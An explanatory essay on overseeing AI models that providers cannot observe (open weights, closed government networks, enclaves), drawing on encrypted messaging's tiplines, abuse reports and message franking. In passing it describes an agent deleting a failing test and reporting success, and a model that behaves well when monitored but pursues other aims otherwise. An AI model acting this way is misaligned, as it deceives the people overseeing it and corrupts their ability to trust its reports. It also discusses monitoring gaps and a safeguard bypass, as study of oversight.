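# Overseeing AI behavior in settings the provider cannot observe

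## When a provider cannot see how its product is used

Overseeing AI behavior means finding out what people do with an AI model, and what the model itself does, after its release. Most of this work currently depends on the fact that the company that developed the model usually runs it too, so every prompt and answer passes through its computers. But the developer cannot see plenty of AI use. People download models and run them on their own machines, armies run them on closed networks, and some services process conversations inside sealed hardware where their own engineers cannot read them.

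Companies that run encrypted messaging services, such as WhatsApp and Signal, have lived with a similar loss for about a decade, and they have worked out ways of dealing with abuse without reading anyone's messages. How much of their experience carries over to AI depends on what exactly the provider has lost in each case. ("Provider" covers both the company that develops an AI model and the company that runs a messaging service.)

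### What a provider does when it can see

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example because a lawsuit put its protections on record. In August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain applications. The detection layer relies partly on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. A provider can run them on the prompt, the answer or both.

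Logs let a provider examine past use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it kept customers' data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. An analyst who spots a new jailbreak on day twenty can search earlier conversations for it and read the suspicious ones before deciding what to do.

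The usual sanction is to close the account. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals in the later period, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. These numbers give limited information because the total combines dangerous misuse, breaches of the terms of service and use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and because nobody outside the company can tell how many accounts deserved a ban but did not receive one.

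A provider that hosts its model can also withdraw it from all users. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both models for every customer because it saw no other way to comply.

How much a provider can see depends partly on commercial pressure. In June 2026 Anthropic refused to offer "zero data retention" (keeping no record of conversations) for its most capable models, even to customers who reached them through another company's cloud. Businesses with sensitive data objected. By September the company was backing away from the rule and promising a system that would eventually give those customers equivalent privacy, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

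### Where the view disappears

In end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the service that carries the messages cannot read them. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that this guarantee covers delivery, and participants can still share the text with anyone they like. A recipient can forward a threatening message to the police without violating that guarantee. The service also still handles metadata, which is data about a message other than its content, such as the sending account, time, size and destination.

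End-to-end encryption works for messaging because the server only passes the text along, but an AI model has to process the text to answer it. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Green judges it practical only for very small models. So for now nobody can hold a strictly end-to-end encrypted chat with a large model on a company's ordinary servers. Anyone who wants privacy from the provider has to run the model somewhere else or on a machine the provider can't see inside.

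Moving the model may only require downloading it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Most releases leave out the training data and training code, although people often call these models "open source". The weights alone are enough to run the model, retrain it and pass on an altered copy without telling the developer.

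In a private deployment, a model runs where its provider has no access to prompts and outputs, such as on a customer's own servers or a closed government network. The deployer is the organization that runs the model for its own staff or customers. The Anthropic lawsuit describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. The US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, had been using a version of Claude called Claude Gov. In early 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing in part that the company could disable or alter the model during a military operation.

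The evidence contradicted the government's argument, and the government retreated from it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Claude Gov does record risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring software cannot intervene. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Anthropic is left with its usage policy, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company has no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

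A provider can keep more oversight than this on a closed network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, not on hardware in the field, and behind safeguards that OpenAI operates. OpenAI can update the classifiers, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. The company says it will be able to verify independently that the department respects OpenAI's limits. This is one party's account of a deal it had made the day before, so it describes intentions more than practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the District Court quotes, but he led a rival company and was in the middle of a dispute at the time.

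The other route is to use an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer built so that even the machine's operator cannot read what it processes. Meta's Incognito Chat relies on one. Green describes a related Apple system, Private Cloud Compute, in which servers load only approved software and keep no long-term record, and each request goes to a different, randomly chosen machine. Each server also supplies an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running, which outsiders can compare with a public log. Green considers this a much weaker guarantee than encryption, because it depends on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right, but far better than an ordinary server that employees can log into.

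| Setting | Can the provider read content? | Can it see metadata? | Can it change the software in use? | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model that the provider hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End-to-end encrypted chat between people | No, unless a participant shares it | Yes | Yes, by updating the app | Yes, by closing the account |
| Downloaded open-weight model | No | No | No | No |
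| Model on a customer's servers or closed network (Claude Gov) | No | Only what the customer passes on | Only by supplying a replacement that the customer accepts | No, it has only the contract |
| Classified cloud deployment with the provider's own safeguards (OpenAI's account) | In part, through classifiers and cleared staff | Presumably | Yes | Yes, by ending the contract |
| AI chat sealed in an enclave | No, if the hardware holds | Some, depending on the design | Yes, but attestation exposes the change | Yes |

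The provider cannot see content in either encrypted chat or downloaded weights, but the two differ in every other column of the table. A messaging company that cannot read messages still writes the app and runs the accounts. It can ship an update that makes mass forwarding harder, add a button for reporting abuse, or cut off a number that sends thousands of messages an hour. Much of what messaging services do about abuse depends on this control. The developer of a downloaded model has no app to update and no accounts to close. Tse and colleagues stress that a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can undo the release. If the developer publishes a fix for a flaw, it reaches only the people who choose to install it. An enclave chat also hides its content, but the provider's control over it is closer to WhatsApp's than to that of a downloaded model's developer.

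The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that many people will use them through a hosting company, which may well be able to see the prompts even though the developer cannot. Tse and colleagues regard the platforms that distribute models, together with the deployers, as the main remaining points of control.

### Misuse, and behavior nobody asked for

People who oversee AI systems look for two kinds of problems. One is misuse, where the user wants something harmful, such as a script for a scam or working malware. The other is bad behavior by the model that the user did not ask for. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent (a model that can use software tools to carry out tasks) to deal with a failing test, and the agent deletes the test and reports success. The programmer did nothing wrong, and nothing in the prompt would look suspicious.

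Both worries came up in the military dispute. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons largely because it thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably. On surveillance, it worried that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A log of prompts could expose an official who ordered unlawful surveillance, but to catch a model that collects too much, someone has to compare what it did with the request.

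Misuse and misbehavior also differ in who is likely to report them. A person who misuses a model has good reason to keep quiet and look for ways around any check. In a chat between people, the recipient of a message can complain about it, but a person misusing an AI model is often the only human in the conversation. A user whose model misbehaves is usually harmed or at least annoyed by it, and may willingly report it if they notice. Messaging companies have little experience with this second problem, because an ordinary messaging app does not write messages or take actions of its own.

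Misuse and model faults also need different remedies. Banning an account stops a misuser, or at least inconveniences one, but it leaves a fault in the model in place for every other user. To fix the fault, the provider must be able to change the software in use.

Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a user's own data, can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless and the user means well. A deployer could unknowingly produce a badly behaved model this way, on a server that no one else can inspect.

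### How official and industry documents describe the gap

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and a review of 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Most of the report is a list of what practitioners find difficult.

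One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Another asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment (one with no outside connection), a question Rao and colleagues record without an answer. Their account of partial visibility is probably more useful. Developers, hosts and application makers each see only part of how a model is used. A developer learns how its model is performing at a customer's site only if the deployer monitors it and reports back, voluntarily or because the law requires it. Logs may contain personal data that the deployer cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can stop the deployer from sharing the rest. Deployers also miss some use, because employees who have an approved AI tool at work sometimes use a personal account instead.

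All of this evidence is testimony from workshops that nobody recorded, and the quotations come from notes. Rao and colleagues did not try to measure how often any of these gaps allows harm. They also classify deceptive behavior by models under security, which they define in terms of attacks and misuse. That is a slightly odd place for it, because a provider could keep out every criminal user and still have a model that cooperates when it detects monitoring and pursues something else when it does not.

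The framework by Tse and colleagues has closer ties to developers. Its sponsors are Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Tse and colleagues are nonetheless frank about the risks of releasing weights, and list "loss of visibility for developers" first among the misuse risks. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source, which makes harm harder to prevent and remedy. They also review an earlier framework for frontier models in general, which Concordia AI helped to write, and mark the measures that fail for open-weight models. Customer identity checks, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it all fail, because each requires users to reach the model through the developer.

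A company that offers its model only through its own servers can enforce rules and monitor usage, but it sees little of what customers eventually do with the answers.

They suggest using indirect signals instead. A developer can study abuse on a comparable hosted model to infer how people use the downloaded one, look at the altered versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. They judge that these techniques "do not close the visibility gap". Abuse on a hosted model comes from people who were willing to use a model that someone was watching, and more careful abusers have a good reason to download one instead.

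The framework leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI systems, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. That may be right, but much of the relevant evidence would have to come from deployments that, according to the framework, developers cannot observe. The lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring than it would normally be.

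### Judging the substitutes

A method used instead of reading everything has to work and leave people some privacy. To judge whether it works, a provider can test its coverage, speed, false alarm rate and resistance to evasion.

Coverage is the share of relevant cases that a method finds. It is hard to measure because it requires some knowledge of the cases the method missed. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, for example, can't be converted into a coverage rate without the total number of cases that warranted a ban. Coverage also depends on how a method searches. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child abuse reports. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known abuse material. Such matching misses material that nobody has catalogued, and a separate classifier for new material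 accounted for another 2,018 reports.

Speed is how long it takes someone who can act on an event to learn of it. A hosted classifier can stop an answer before the user sees it, while a complaint may take weeks to arrive. A late report is still useful if the provider can then fix the model or close the account. For downloaded weights, it is mostly useful for warning other people.

False alarms matter more than people tend to expect because harmful use is rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million conversations involve misuse, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the misuse but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations. It will flag 90 real cases and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. A provider can sort them out by reading the flagged conversations, though this takes work. If it can't read them, it must either act on a signal that is nearly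 always wrong or do nothing.

Resistance to evasion is how well a method holds up against someone who is trying to beat it. It matters more for deliberate misuse than for accidental misuse. A developer can ship a filter along with its open weights, but Tse and colleagues say that anyone who has the weights can switch it off. They still recommend the filter because it helps against accidental misuse and gives deployers something to build on. For example, it may protect a hospital that has no wish to remove it, even if a criminal could remove it in a minute.

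The effect on privacy depends on who receives the information, whether the provider, an employer, a regulator or the police, and on whether they receive a conversation, a score or a count. Metadata alone can reveal a lot. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which found that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user, even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing.

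Consent gets complicated as soon as more than one person is involved. Green imagines a WhatsApp group in which one member turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages in readable form, though the others haven't agreed to it. AI deployments have the same problem. An employer may accept monitoring on behalf of its staff, who may then paste in letters from customers who don't know about it. Green has little faith in legal consent, because he expects companies to bury it in terms of service that nobody reads.

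The remaining test is how easily someone could widen the measure beyond its original purpose. Green points to European proposals for scanning private messages. The EU's proposal covered both known and new images of child abuse, and at various points it included conversations that look like grooming. The British proposal extended to hate speech, terrorism and fraud, and one amendment would have added pictures of migrants crossing the Channel in small boats. Widening a tool that compares images with a list requires adding images to the list. Green worries that if everyone's phone had a general-purpose AI model, a government would only have to ask it a different question.

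## Reports from inside encrypted chats: tiplines and abuse reports

Anyone in an encrypted conversation can pass on messages that the messaging service can't read. WhatsApp users have two main places to send them. One is a tipline, an account or phone number to which people forward messages they want someone, usually a fact-checker, to examine. The other is the messaging service itself, which receives in-app reports and can act against the sender. Both work without weakening the encryption, but only if someone in the conversation decides to use them.

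### How a tipline works

To run a tipline, a fact-checking organization opens a WhatsApp account and advertises the number. Someone who receives a doubtful message, such as a photograph of a leaked government circular, forwards it to that number. Software compares the message with claims the organization has already checked and, if it finds a match, immediately sends back the existing article. Otherwise the message waits for a journalist, who decides whether it contains a checkable claim, looks for evidence and publishes a verdict, which the tipline sends to the user. *Lead Stories Launches Fact Checking Tipline on WhatsApp* (Schenk, 2024) describes a tipline in which every tip goes to the site's reporters while the software searches for an earlier fact-check.

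The matching has to work even when people crop pictures or reword sentences. For images, software can compute a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Research note*, treated two images as the same if their hashes differed in fewer than 31 bits. For text, they used a language model to turn each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and treated two messages as the same claim if their lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (identical lists score 1). In an earlier test, the text method had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches, of 0.73 out of 1 across all the languages and 0.85 for English and Hindi.

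Fact-checking new claims sent to tiplines takes days. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, studied 580 text messages that 451 people had sent to members of Ekta, a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organizations. The organizations published their fact-checks an average of 2.92 days after the first tip about a claim. They finished about 94 percent within four days, though a few took weeks.

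About 66 percent of the messages received no verdict because they were out of scope or contained too little information to assess. One person asked for the capital of India, and another begged somebody to talk to them because "the matter is serious." People use a tipline like an ordinary chat because it looks like one, so someone has to sort through all the messages they send.

Fact-checkers have nonetheless adopted the idea widely. By late 2021, WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organizations with accounts on its service, according to Kazemi and colleagues. More recent tiplines also deal with AI-generated material. Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) describes one in India, a joint project with the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an industry group. People can forward audio notes and videos to it to find out whether AI made them. In a report under the European Union's code on disinformation,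 WhatsApp says its fact-checking partnerships rely on users to initiate reports. Few figures have been published on how many people used tiplines in 2025 and 2026, and the best evidence of what a tipline catches is still from 2019.

### The 2019 Indian election

During India's 2019 general election, an organization called PROTO ran a WhatsApp tipline with technical help from WhatsApp. It received 157,995 messages in four months, of which 82,676 were distinct. Over the same period, researchers collected messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics, which anyone could join through an openly shared link. Kazemi and colleagues therefore had about 669,000 texts and 1.3 million images to compare with the tips.

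The tipline received 67 percent of the images shared more than 100 times in the public groups, and 23 percent of such text messages. Only 12 of 119 popular clusters of text messages, or 10 percent, matched a claim or tweet that Indian fact-checkers had addressed in that period. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that fact-checkers were mostly watching Facebook and Twitter and missing what circulated on WhatsApp. The comparison is somewhat biased in the tipline's favor, since a tipline collects whatever people send it, while fact-checkers publish only what they have had time to check.

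The most popular images also tended to reach the tipline before the public groups. Among images that turned up in both places, about half appeared in the public groups first, but around 80 percent of the most-shared tenth reached the tipline first. Popular images were probably already moving through private chats before anyone posted them in a large public group. This is consistent with the fact that three quarters of the distinct images on the tipline never appeared in the public groups.

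Among items that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, 38.9 percent of the image shares and 32 percent of the text shares in the groups came after the first tip. At best, a correction could have prevented roughly that much of the sharing in the groups, if it had gone out instantly and everyone had heeded it. Real corrections take longer. For a typical checkable claim, half of the tips arrived within five hours and 90 percent within 128 hours. If fact-checkers had needed three days, the average for Ekta's members in 2021, most people who asked about a claim would have done so before an answer existed.

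The 67 percent figure calls for caution because it comes from one election, when the press and a Facebook campaign had advertised the tipline. Kazemi and colleagues say they don't know how a quieter period would compare. The public groups may also be a poor benchmark. Private groups carry the overwhelming majority of WhatsApp messages, as *Synopsis* (2025) points out, and nobody knows what share of the popular content in them reached the tipline. Several of the researchers worked at Meedan, the nonprofit that makes the tipline's software, although they are fairly open about these limits.

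The figure also doesn't measure how much misinformation the tipline caught. Kazemi and colleagues had no fact-checks for the submissions, so a popular, accurate message would count as a success. A journalist they hired reviewed the 559 largest clusters of similar texts and found that 257 contained a checkable claim. The rest were mostly advertising or messages about the tipline itself. The largest election cluster was bad advice to voters who found their names missing from the electoral roll. People submitted it 2,121 times in five languages. Another 1,000 submissions concerned a rumor that three blue ticks next to a WhatsApp message meant the government had seen it.

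PROTO's tipline also disappointed some of its users. When the project launched, Poynter, a journalism institute, noted that it existed mainly to gather research data and did not promise everyone a reply. People evidently wanted replies, because they kept writing back to ask about tips that nobody had checked. Kazemi and colleagues knew of no successful tipline that served research alone, which suggests that people stop sending tips when they get nothing back.

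### Why popular messages come to light

A little probability explains most of the pattern. Suppose that each person who sees a message reports it with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that a given viewer stays silent is 1 − p, and the chance that all n viewers do is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nobody has measured the real reporting rate, but if one viewer in a thousand reports (p = 0.001), a message with 100 viewers has about a 10 percent chance of being reported. The chance rises to 63 percent with 1,000 viewers and 99 percent with 5,000. A tipline can therefore find nearly every message that spreads widely, even if very few viewers report.

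The same assumption explains the timing, because it implies that the first report comes, on average, from about the thousandth viewer. If an image eventually reaches 100,000 people, fact-checkers hear of it when about 1 percent of them have seen it, but if it reaches only 2,000, they hear of it when about half of them have.

If images and texts had the same number of viewers, each viewer would have to be about four times as likely to report an image as a text to produce the gap between 67 percent for images and 23 percent for texts. People may be that much more likely to report images, since they may wonder whether a startling photograph is real. The software may also have failed to recognize some texts that reached the tipline, because reworded texts are harder to match than resized pictures.

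The formula's weak point is its assumption that people decide independently whether to report a message. People in a group chat tend to know each other and often agree, and a rumor that flatters the group may raise no doubts in any of them. If 5,000 like-minded people see a message and each has only a one in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does falls from 99 percent to about 5 percent. So a tipline could do well on average and still miss rumors that circulate only among people who want to believe them.

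### Finding a rumor and correcting it

Finding a false story through a tipline does not by itself change anyone's mind. The evidence on whether corrections change minds comes from experiments in which organizations sent them over WhatsApp to people who hadn't asked about a particular claim.

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) describes an experiment during Zimbabwe's first COVID-19 lockdown with Kubatana, a civil society group with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. Kubatana sent one short message a week for two weeks. The first explained how the virus spreads and why distancing helps, and the second debunked fake cures. A random half of the subscriber lists got each message on Monday, and the other half got it on Saturday. A survey went to everyone on Thursday, when only the Monday group had received that week's message. The Monday group scored 0.26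 standard deviations higher on factual questions, or about 7 percentage points more correct answers.

Bowles and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were breaking the lockdown. Few would admit to it, so the researchers asked respondents how many activities on a list they had done in the past three days, but not which ones. Some respondents saw a list of four innocent activities, and others saw the same list plus a visit to friends or family. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who made such visits, without revealing who did. The estimate was 37 percent among people who had not yet received the message and 7 percent among those who had.

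A 30-point drop from a single WhatsApp message is hard to take at face value. Only 1 to 2 percent of subscribers answered the survey, roughly 870 responses, and this way of asking gives imprecise estimates. The subscribers had also chosen to get news from a human rights organization, so they were probably more willing than most people to believe it, as Bowles and colleagues acknowledge.

A longer experiment in South Africa found much smaller effects. The fact-checking organization Africa Check sent three fact-checks every two weeks for six months to social media users in the study. Some got a one-sentence summary of each with a link, others got one of three versions of a podcast, and a control group got nothing. Most of the people receiving fact-checks also took monthly quizzes about them and earned more money for good scores. About 4,500 people completed the final survey. Fact-checks combined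 with these quizzes made people 0.06 standard deviations better at telling true stories from false ones that Africa Check had not covered, and 0.11 standard deviations more skeptical of well-known conspiracy theories. Participants who got fact-checks but were quizzed on popular culture showed little improvement in telling true from false, mainly because they paid less attention to the fact-checks. Participants opened only about 11 percent of the links. The short texts did at least as well as the podcasts, but neither format changed where people got their news or how often they reported checking it.

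People who use a tipline have asked a question, so they may pay more attention to the answer. But they already had doubts. The person who most needs the correction is someone else in the group who believed the message and forwarded it, and that person will see the fact-check only if the user posts it there. Once posted, the correction may spread further. Shahi and Hale cite research which found that people pass corrections on at a high rate when the corrections come from someone close to them. Neither experiment measured how a tipline's reply affects the beliefs of the person who asked or of anyone else in the chat.

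### Reporting a message to the service

Tiplines are of little use against a threat sent to one person. Only the recipient can report it, and he or she wants the sender stopped rather than a fact-check. In-app reporting is meant for this case. The recipient's phone has already decrypted the message, and when the user taps "report," the app sends a readable copy to the service's moderators. Existing systems also send some of the surrounding messages, because moderators often can't judge a message without them (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025, *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*). If the moderators agree with the complaint, they can act against the sender's account.

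But a moderator on an encrypted service has no original to compare with the report. Someone with a modified app could invent a threat and attribute it to an enemy. Facebook's solution, for the encrypted chats it called Secret Conversations, was message franking. It works like this:

1. The sender's app picks a random key and uses it to compute a commitment to the message. A commitment is a short string that works like a sealed envelope: it gives nothing away about the message, and nobody can later find a different message that fits it. The app encrypts the message and the key together, and sends them with the commitment attached.
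2. The server can't read the message, but it knows which account sent it. Using a secret key of its own, the server computes a tag that covers the commitment and details such as the sender and the time. It delivers the tag along with the encrypted message.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that it fits the commitment. If it doesn't, the app rejects the message. If the user later makes a report, the app opens the commitment by sending the service the message, its key, the commitment and the tag.
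4. The server checks that the tag is its own, which proves that this commitment came from this sender. Then it checks that the key and the reported message fit the commitment. If both checks pass, the message is genuine.

The server gets no information about the content of a message unless someone reports it. It doesn't have to store the message or the tag either, because the recipient's phone keeps them.

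The scheme must prevent a recipient from reporting a message that the sender never sent, and a sender from sending a message that the recipient can read but can't report. Facebook's first design didn't prevent the second. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation schemes for encrypted services, describes an attack that made reports of an abusive attachment fail. Later designs come with proofs that rule out such attacks, but according to *Outside Looking In* (2022), some encrypted services have no franking.

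Genuine messages can still mislead. In an example from Namavari and Ristenpart, Bob appears to mock Alice's loss because her report leaves out the earlier message he was answering. Every message she includes would pass the checks. Timestamps don't fully solve the problem, because Bob may have sent his answer before the news of the loss reached his phone.

Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the server keep four counters for each two-person conversation, recording how many messages each person has sent and received. Whenever a message is sent or received, the server issues a tagged record of the current counts. Suppose Alice reports two of Bob's messages, and the records show they were the fourth and ninth he sent. The moderator can tell that four messages in between are missing, and can also see which of Alice's messages had reached Bob before he wrote each one. Alice can report her own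 messages too, because Bob's app has confirmed receiving them. Counting doesn't reveal any message content to the server, but the server has to keep the counts up to date for every conversation, which is awkward for a company that spreads its traffic over many machines. A variant stores the counts on users' phones instead.

### What providers say about reports

The best-known evidence on how useful such reports are comes from the companies that receive them. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online services in spring 2021 about how they deal with abuse. Thirteen people from 11 companies and organizations answered. Their services ranged from WhatsApp, with about 2 billion monthly users, to a discussion site with about 2,000. All 13 said their services used reports from users or outsiders, while fewer said they used human review, automated scanning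 or metadata analysis.

Pfefferkorn then asked which of three methods each provider found most useful against 12 kinds of abuse. The table shows how many providers chose each method, with the count for the ten large providers in parentheses.

| Kind of abuse | User reports | Automated scanning of content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 7 (4) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Hate speech | 6 (3) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
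| Self-harm | 6 (3) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 5 (3) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Phishing and malware | 5 (3) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) |
| Misinformation | 5 (2) | 0 (0) | 3 (3) |
| Terrorism | 4 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Adult pornography | 4 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Bots | 4 (1) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) |
| Grooming and other sexual exploitation of children | 3 (1) | 3 (3) | 2 (2) |
| Spam | 3 (2) | 3 (2) | 3 (3) |
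| Child sexual abuse images | 2 (1) | 7 (6) | 0 (0) |

User reports ranked first in nine categories of abuse. Even the nine companies that scanned content preferred reports in seven categories. Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption would harm most anti-abuse work less than governments suppose, because companies can still receive reports after they lose the ability to scan.

This conclusion is probably right about harassment and hate speech, where the recipient is often the victim and context matters a lot. For other kinds of abuse, it depends heavily on answers from three small websites. Among the large providers alone, reports rank first without a tie in only five categories, while metadata ranks first for misinformation and bots, and scanning ranks first for phishing. The survey didn't define "most useful", so respondents could have been thinking of accuracy, volume or cost. One respondent,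 who had left Yahoo more than 14 years earlier, was describing Yahoo Groups, which had closed. The answers predate the use of large language models to sort content, which may have made scanning more attractive.

Child sexual abuse images are the clearest exception to the case for reports. People who trade them willingly have no reason to report each other, whether in pairs or in larger groups. Pfefferkorn did not ask providers why they rated reports so low for these images, and willing recipients may be only part of the reason. She cites research at Facebook in which people who shared such images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers three to one. Some people who receive images from these non-malicious sharers would presumably complain if the app made it easy. In another survey she cites, most minors were confident that they knew how to use reporting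 tools, but fewer than half had used them for potentially harmful encounters.

The companies could have made reporting easier. Of the 12 that offered in-app reports, 11 let people report spam, but only eight had an option for child abuse images and six for misinformation. One company found that people reported misuse by businesses even though its form had no category for it, but a frightened teenager may well give up if none of the options describes what happened.

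### Objections to reporting

The obvious privacy objection is that the sender never agreed to let the company read the message. *Outside Looking In* gives the usual reply that participants remain free to share what they receive, a point Green makes about encryption in general. It would be odd if someone who sent threats could stop the recipient from reporting them.

The reply is less convincing for the messages around the reported one. In a group chat, these may include somebody's medical news or a remark from someone uninvolved in the dispute. *SoK* discusses how reporting one abusive message can expose a whole session, and describes schemes that let the victim disclose only selected parts. Namavari and Ristenpart cite research in which users wanted more say over what moderators see. Their own scheme would give users that say and show the moderator where text is missing. A reporter could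 then leave out something private without seeming deceptive, although the moderator would still have to decide without the missing text.

Tiplines raise a similar issue because a forwarded message can contain other people's names and phone numbers. Meedan's *Cryptochat* project developed a legal and ethical framework for collecting tips with users' consent, but that consent comes only from the person who forwards the message. Researchers who study the tips generally see anonymous identifiers in place of phone numbers.

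Another objection is that people will lie, or try to get their opponents banned. Franking stops them from inventing messages, but a hundred people can still report a genuine message that broke no rule. Pfefferkorn mentions a Twitter trial in three countries in which only about 10 percent of misinformation reports were actionable, even though Twitter could see the posts and their context. Moderators of an encrypted chat see only what the reporter sends, which makes a misleading complaint harder to spot. For tiplines, Kazemi and colleagues worry about people who flood the line with requests, corrupt the data with fake tips or send disturbing pictures to the staff. They recommend menus and a cap on requests per user, which also slow down honest users slightly, and an overlay to hide images that may be explicit.

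Deniability is a subtler loss. Many encrypted messaging systems are built so that a recipient can't prove to a third party what the sender wrote, because the recipient's phone holds keys that could have produced the same message. This protects people whose private remarks leak. According to *SoK*, the main challenge for franking is to hold senders accountable without giving up this protection. Facebook's approach preserves part of it because only the company has the key that verifies the tags. A journalist who obtains a franked message can't verify it without the company's help, but the company can, and a court may believe the company.

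*Outside Looking In* notes that franking can help someone who receives and reports child abuse images by showing that they received the material and did not originate it. It also warns that newer variants of franking could break the guarantee of a private conversation, and urges services to be clear about exactly what their systems protect.

### Tracing the first sender

A franked report identifies the account that sent a message to the person complaining, but not who wrote the message or who sent it first. India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require large messaging services to be able to identify the first originator of a message within India when a court or an authorized official orders it. Such orders are allowed only for serious matters, such as national security, public order and sexual crimes, and only when less intrusive methods won't work. The service does not have to disclose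 what any message contained.

WhatsApp challenged the requirement in the Delhi High Court in 2021. At a hearing in April 2024, its lawyer told the judges that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break its encryption. The court had not yet ruled, and the requirement remained law.

The government's limits on the orders answer some of the privacy concerns, and its purpose is understandable. If a rumor about kidnappers gets someone killed, the police will want to know who started it, and a report from the last person to receive it won't show that. But the service can't know in advance which message a court will ask about, so it would need a record that could trace any message.

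Franking doesn't create such a record. Each time someone forwards a message, the app makes a new commitment with a new random key, so the server can't link two copies of the same text. To trace a message, the service would need something that links the copies, such as a fingerprint that is always the same for the same text. But anyone with access to the fingerprints could then compute the fingerprint of a known text, such as a protest leaflet, and list every account that had sent it, even if no sender or recipient had reported it.

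Tracing may also lead to the wrong person. The first account to send a picture on WhatsApp may belong to someone who copied it from a website, perhaps to ask a friend whether it was true. If a message began abroad, the Indian rules treat the first person to send it within India as the originator. A careful propagandist could use a foreign number or a stolen phone, and the police would then identify someone who had innocently passed the message on.

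## Reports of AI behavior from users, deployers and outsiders

Abuse reports work in encrypted chats because the recipient of a message can object to it. With an AI model, the user is often the only person in the conversation, and whether they would complain depends on what went wrong.

### Who could be the witness

Someone who gets a model's help with building a weapon won't report it, and no one else sees the conversation. When thousands of people see a rumor, one of them is more likely to report it, but even a million of these conversations could produce no reports because each is seen only by the person misusing the model.

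Other people sometimes know about misuse and report it. In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip about a few contractors at companies that label data for it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable and was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The flaw had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do so because it controlled access to the models, which it could not have done if the contractors had downloaded them.

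Some misuse also leaves evidence that outsiders can find. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes altered open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Presumably the images and the altered models revealed this, but outsiders would have no such evidence of weapon instructions that stay on one laptop.

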